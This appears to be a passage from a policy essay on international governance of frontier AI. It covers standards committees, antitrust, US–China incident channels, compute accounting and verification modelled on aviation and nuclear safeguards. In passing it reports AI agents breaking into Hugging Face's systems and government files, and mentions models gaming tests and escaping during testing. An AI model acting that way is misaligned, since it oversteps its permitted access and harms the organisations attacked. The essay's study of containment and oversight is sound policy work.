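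Kierans and colleagues suggest learning from DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which requires documentation throughout a program's life. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. Engineers can't trace an AI model's behaviour this way, because nobody writes it line by line. But a sandbox, a network filter and a stop system are ordinary software, so developers could document and test them in much the same way. Standards bodies could start with these controls while researchers work on how to measure the models.

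The European delays show how slowly committees can move even with a legal deadline. The blog adamleonsmith attributes the delays to the complexity of the subject, limited resources, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covers. The American agencies needed no international vote or legally binding text, so they could publish their ten practices less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would be sensible for an agency to publish a method first, let companies and auditors try it for a year, and then offer the improved version to ISO.

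### Large firms on the committees

A small drafting group works faster, but fewer people know what it is doing. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant had also questioned the Commission about the range of experts on the committee (European Ombudsman, 2026).

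Large companies have an advantage because they can pay several employees to attend meetings for years. They also know the most about the controls, so excluding them would produce worse standards. But they may write requirements that match what they already do, or that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

Companies can influence a standard by recruiting people to vote on it. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, voted on whether to allow plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the efforts of Allied Tube, a steel conduit maker, to influence the code were not immune from antitrust law. For AI standards,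 publishing the names and employers of committee members would make such tactics easier to spot, and public money for independent experts would make them harder to carry out.

### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Standards are usually lawful if any company can meet them and they serve a technical purpose, so an agreement about how to measure a stop should be fairly safe legally. An agreement to delay releases or limit the growth of capabilities is riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested common limits on pretraining, which would be closer to the second kind.

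On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone may not be enough to win, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. But antitrust damages are tripled, so even a weak case can make a company's lawyers wary of joint safety work.

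Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman's position is persuasive for test methods and stop procedures, which companies can discuss without mentioning prices or release dates. Amodei's request makes more sense for a joint pause, the kind of agreement most likely to bring a lawsuit. Guidance would help much less with a pause than with test methods and stop procedures. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, but customers could still sue. Only Congress could reliably protect companies from those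 suits. It could also make the exemption unnecessary by making the safety requirement law, because companies don't need an agreement with competitors to do what the law already requires.

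## Prospects and obstacles for international agreement

Congress can require American developers to take precautions, but it can't regulate what a laboratory in Beijing does inside China. Other countries' laws have similar limits, while an AI agent can attack a server in any country. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, protects human rights and democracy but sets no tests for containing a model. On controls for frontier models, governments have mostly cooperated by sharing research and comparing tests.

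### Four levels of cooperation

| Level | What it needs | How far it had got by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Experts whom many governments trust, and access to evidence | A UN panel has published a preliminary report and one brief |
| Shared test methods | The same tasks, instructions, tools and scoring | National institutes have run several joint tests |
| Mutual recognition of results | A minimum standard, and trust in other countries' testers | No known agreement for frontier models |
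| Binding limits with verification | A measurable limit, inspectors and consequences for cheating | Proposals only |

#### Shared science

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. According to Global Issues, the panel reports every year on non-military AI, and its work will inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose rules.

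The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that failures can cross borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. If the same monitoring fault caused one incident in each of six countries, each government might treat its case as a fluke. The panel can't demand records, and its brief on the Hugging Face incident relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research. A shared database of incidents would help the panel more than another report, and governments could create one without a treaty.

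AI summits have paid less attention to safety over time. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in 2025, the American and British governments refused to sign the final statement, and Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety. The 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit.

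#### Shared test methods

Britain and the United States founded the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023, and leaders meeting in Seoul later agreed to link such institutes in a network. In the network's first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the same Meta model. A second test covered ten languages. In July 2025 the members studied how to test agents, especially for cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates the network, whose members include Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU, but not China.

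Common methods matter because small differences in a test can change the result. If one institute had given GPT-6 Astra the AI Security Institute's original instructions and another the plainer ones, they would have reported failure rates of 52% and 8% for the same model.

None of those three joint exercises tested a sandbox or a stop system. A stop drill would be a good choice for the next one, because testers can time it without seeing the model's weights or learning how the developer trained it.

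#### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. European and American regulators already do this for many inspections of medicine factories. If five governments each used ten specialists to test a model, they would need 50 specialists in total. With mutual recognition, one team of ten could do most of the testing. Fewer governments would also need a copy of the model's weights, which would reduce the risk of theft.

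Developers could take their models to the most lenient tester, so governments would have to agree on a minimum standard. They have no common rule on how often a monitor or a sandbox may fail. A certificate stating that a model "passed a propensity test" would mean little abroad, because OpenAI's test and the AI Security Institute's test ranked the same two models in opposite order.

### The US–China talks

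American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed the talks in 2026 as part of trade negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the trade board set up after the leaders' meeting that May excluded AI and advanced chips. By September, however, China's commerce ministry had reported a first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

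During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Stan found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and Berkowitz writes that it is unclear what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

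After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of a "major military operation", which is much narrower. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge resembles a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither pledge covers a commercial model that escapes during a test.

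#### What an alert channel needs

Published accounts of the agenda overlap more than the leaders' speeches do. Ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the talks also aim for a shared view of major risks such as out-of-control agents. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

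The most specific proposals come from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposes that China and the United States define a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. These are the right questions, and diplomats have answered similar ones before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that lists what a country must report when radiation may cross its border. For AI, governments could start from the definition of a "control incident" in the October guidance from American agencies.

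A government can warn another about an incident only after a company has reported it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI understood what had happened by 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company and California's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, 24 days after the attack, to tell the state, which would still have had to pass the report to Washington. For a hotline between governments to work, each must require companies to report within a day or two.

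Jerry McNerney, a California state senator quoted in the same Chinese commentary, suggests that his state could go first and build trust. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California has signed non-binding climate agreements with China and could exchange test methods under a similar agreement.

### National rules that could converge or clash

Australia has proposed requiring frontier AI companies to accept independent evaluations and quickly report incidents to the government. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that the proposal followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal, and that Parliament had not passed the bill by 11 November.

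The Australian plan would fit well with Europe's requirements to evaluate models and report serious incidents. The Australian AI Safety Institute has a budget of A$29.9 million over four years, so it couldn't examine every frontier model in depth. It would probably have to rely on private evaluators or accept results from institutes such as Britain's. The plan could also cause friction with Washington. When the US Commerce Department reorganised its AI institute in 2025, it told the institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

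China already uses numerical pass marks in a test for public AI services, which its cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the service, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On separate sets of questions, the service must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The test shows that a regulator can set a clear standard, but it mostly covers what a model may write, including political content, and a 90% pass mark would be far too low for a sandbox meant to contain a model. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee updated in 2025, lists loss of human control among its risks, so it is a better starting point for a common standard.

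Countries may also divide into groups with different rules. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). If those countries adopt Chinese tests while Australia and Europe use the institutes' methods, a developer could face two sets of tests that measure different things. The two groups could reduce this problem by jointly trialling one containment test before either writes its method into law.

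### How to check compliance

Inspectors could check that a developer keeps certain controls working, or that it does not train a model above some limit. Controls are easier to check because inspectors can test them at a known site. They can watch a shutdown drill, try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, and read logs from a machine that the AI agents can't alter. To enforce a training limit, inspectors must also find any computers that the developer hasn't declared.

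| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The sites, training runs and incidents a developer admits to | Omissions | Ready |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | They don't show what the chips are doing | Ready for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared controls work | Inspectors visit only sites they know about | Methods exist, but no international inspectorate |
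| Compute records | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' capacity | The operator usually keeps the records | Partly ready, especially where an outside cloud company holds them |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | They reveal nothing about its work | Early products |
| Chip records of training | Whether a run matches its declaration | A state might tamper with the chips | Research |

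#### Compute accounts

Inspectors could compare the computing power a company's chips can supply with the use it records, much as auditors check stock in a warehouse. Suppose each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A company with that many chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If its records account for 33 million, the missing 3.5 million would be enough for a hidden run of that size.

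To rule out such a run, the records must account for at least 92% of the capacity. This gets harder as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a hidden run would need only about 0.5 million chip-days, and the records would have to account for nearly 99%.

Random spot checks would help inspectors find hidden training runs. If a hidden run occupies 1% of the chips at a site while inspectors are there, checking 299 chips at random gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one that is part of the run. This assumes that the chips are at a declared site and that a check can distinguish secret training from ordinary work for customers, which is still difficult. A cluster of 100,000 chips might draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but 10,000 chips would need only about 14 megawatts and could finish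 the same run in less than ten months.

#### Checks built into chips

A trusted server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025. Location checks could reveal smuggled chips, but a chip in the right place may still be running a forbidden experiment.

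The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give its training records to inspectors, who would repeat a small part of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Nobody has shown that this would work against a government that can take the chips apart.

Such checks also need chips that both countries trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features in its H20 chips, so China is unlikely to accept an American design that it can't examine. China is also building its own chips, as Bessent acknowledged after Shenzhen. A monitoring system built into American chips would cover less of China's computing if China used fewer of them.

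### What aviation and nuclear safeguards offer

#### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Countries must announce where their own rules differ, and the agency audits national regulators. A country must recognise another's certificates if they meet the minimum standards, so an airliner doesn't need a complete new inspection each time it crosses a border.

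Most of the system that aviation regulators use to recognise each other's safety certifications would carry over to AI. Governments could agree on minimum tests, publish where their own rules differ, and audit each other's testing institutes before relying on their results. They should also keep the right to withdraw recognition quickly. In aviation, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the American regulator that had certified the aircraft did.

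Aviation's enforcement methods would transfer less well to AI. A country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator fails a US review. Governments could restrict companies that sell access to models running on their own servers, but they can't easily stop people from downloading a model.

#### Nuclear safeguards

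The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' declarations of nuclear material through inspections, seals, cameras and samples. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity in the countries that accept it. An AI agreement should include that power from the start, because a developer could meet every requirement at its declared data centres while training models at undeclared ones.

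The International Atomic Energy Agency can rely on a stable measure. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software doesn't change that figure much. An equivalent threshold for AI training would need regular revision as software improves, so a treaty should let a technical body lower it without a new round of ratification.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons while the others accepted full inspections. Under an AI agreement, the leading powers themselves would have to accept inspections. American and Russian arms control is a closer model. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which both accepted because each could inspect the other. But inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

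### The obstacles

#### Rivalry

The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent argued that American companies need to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way won't readily accept a limit that lets its rival catch up.

Rivals can still agree on how to handle accidents, since neither gains from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The 1971 US-Soviet notification agreement didn't require either side to give up any weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts think the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, although the September summit produced no major breakthrough. A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the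 United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments should therefore staff the AI channel with technical experts who talk regularly and can send a warning without waiting for ministers.

#### Secrecy

Companies don't want foreign inspectors to learn how they train models, and armed forces want to keep their models' capabilities secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar worry by letting a country cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers during an inspection, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns. Inspectors of AI systems could likewise test the network filter and the stop system without copying the model's weights.

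The UN panel's reports do not cover military AI, and any treaty would probably exclude it too at first. A developer could then avoid inspection by moving a risky experiment to a military data centre. Governments could at least apply the channel for reporting incidents to military systems, because a country whose servers are under attack needs a warning regardless of who owns the agent.

#### Disagreement about the risk

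In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Scientists disagree too, and the UN panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

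Governments can cooperate on smaller failures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's systems does something both governments prohibit. The disagreement matters much more for a cap on training. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely would see the cap as a large sacrifice with almost no benefit, and better inspections wouldn't change its mind.

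#### Weak enforcement

No international court can force the United States or China to open an AI laboratory to inspectors. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, despite years of inspections and threats. An AI inspectorate would also be unable to stop a country that was prepared to accept the consequences of defying it.

Inspections can give others time to react, and market access gives companies a reason to comply. If the EU, Australia and Japan all required the same containment test, a developer that refused it would lose customers in all three. Such a group could begin without the United States or China. It would have little influence over a laboratory that sells nothing abroad, and the United States might retaliate if it saw the test as a barrier to American companies.

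#### Open-weight models

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If only American companies stopped releasing closed models for six months, open-weight models could match the closed models already released after about three months, assuming they kept improving at the same pace. Their progress might slow, since some developers train their models on the answers of closed models.

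Rules on training and publication can cover open-weight models, even though nobody can recall published copies. Training such a model near the frontier still takes a large computing cluster, which few organisations have. The rules would have to apply before publication, and to the model without its safeguards.

China's agreement is essential. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders, so a purely American rule would not cover the strongest downloadable model. Chinese companies win users and influence abroad by giving their models away, so a ban on publication is unlikely. A shared test before publication would hurt them much less, and it falls within the exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent described.
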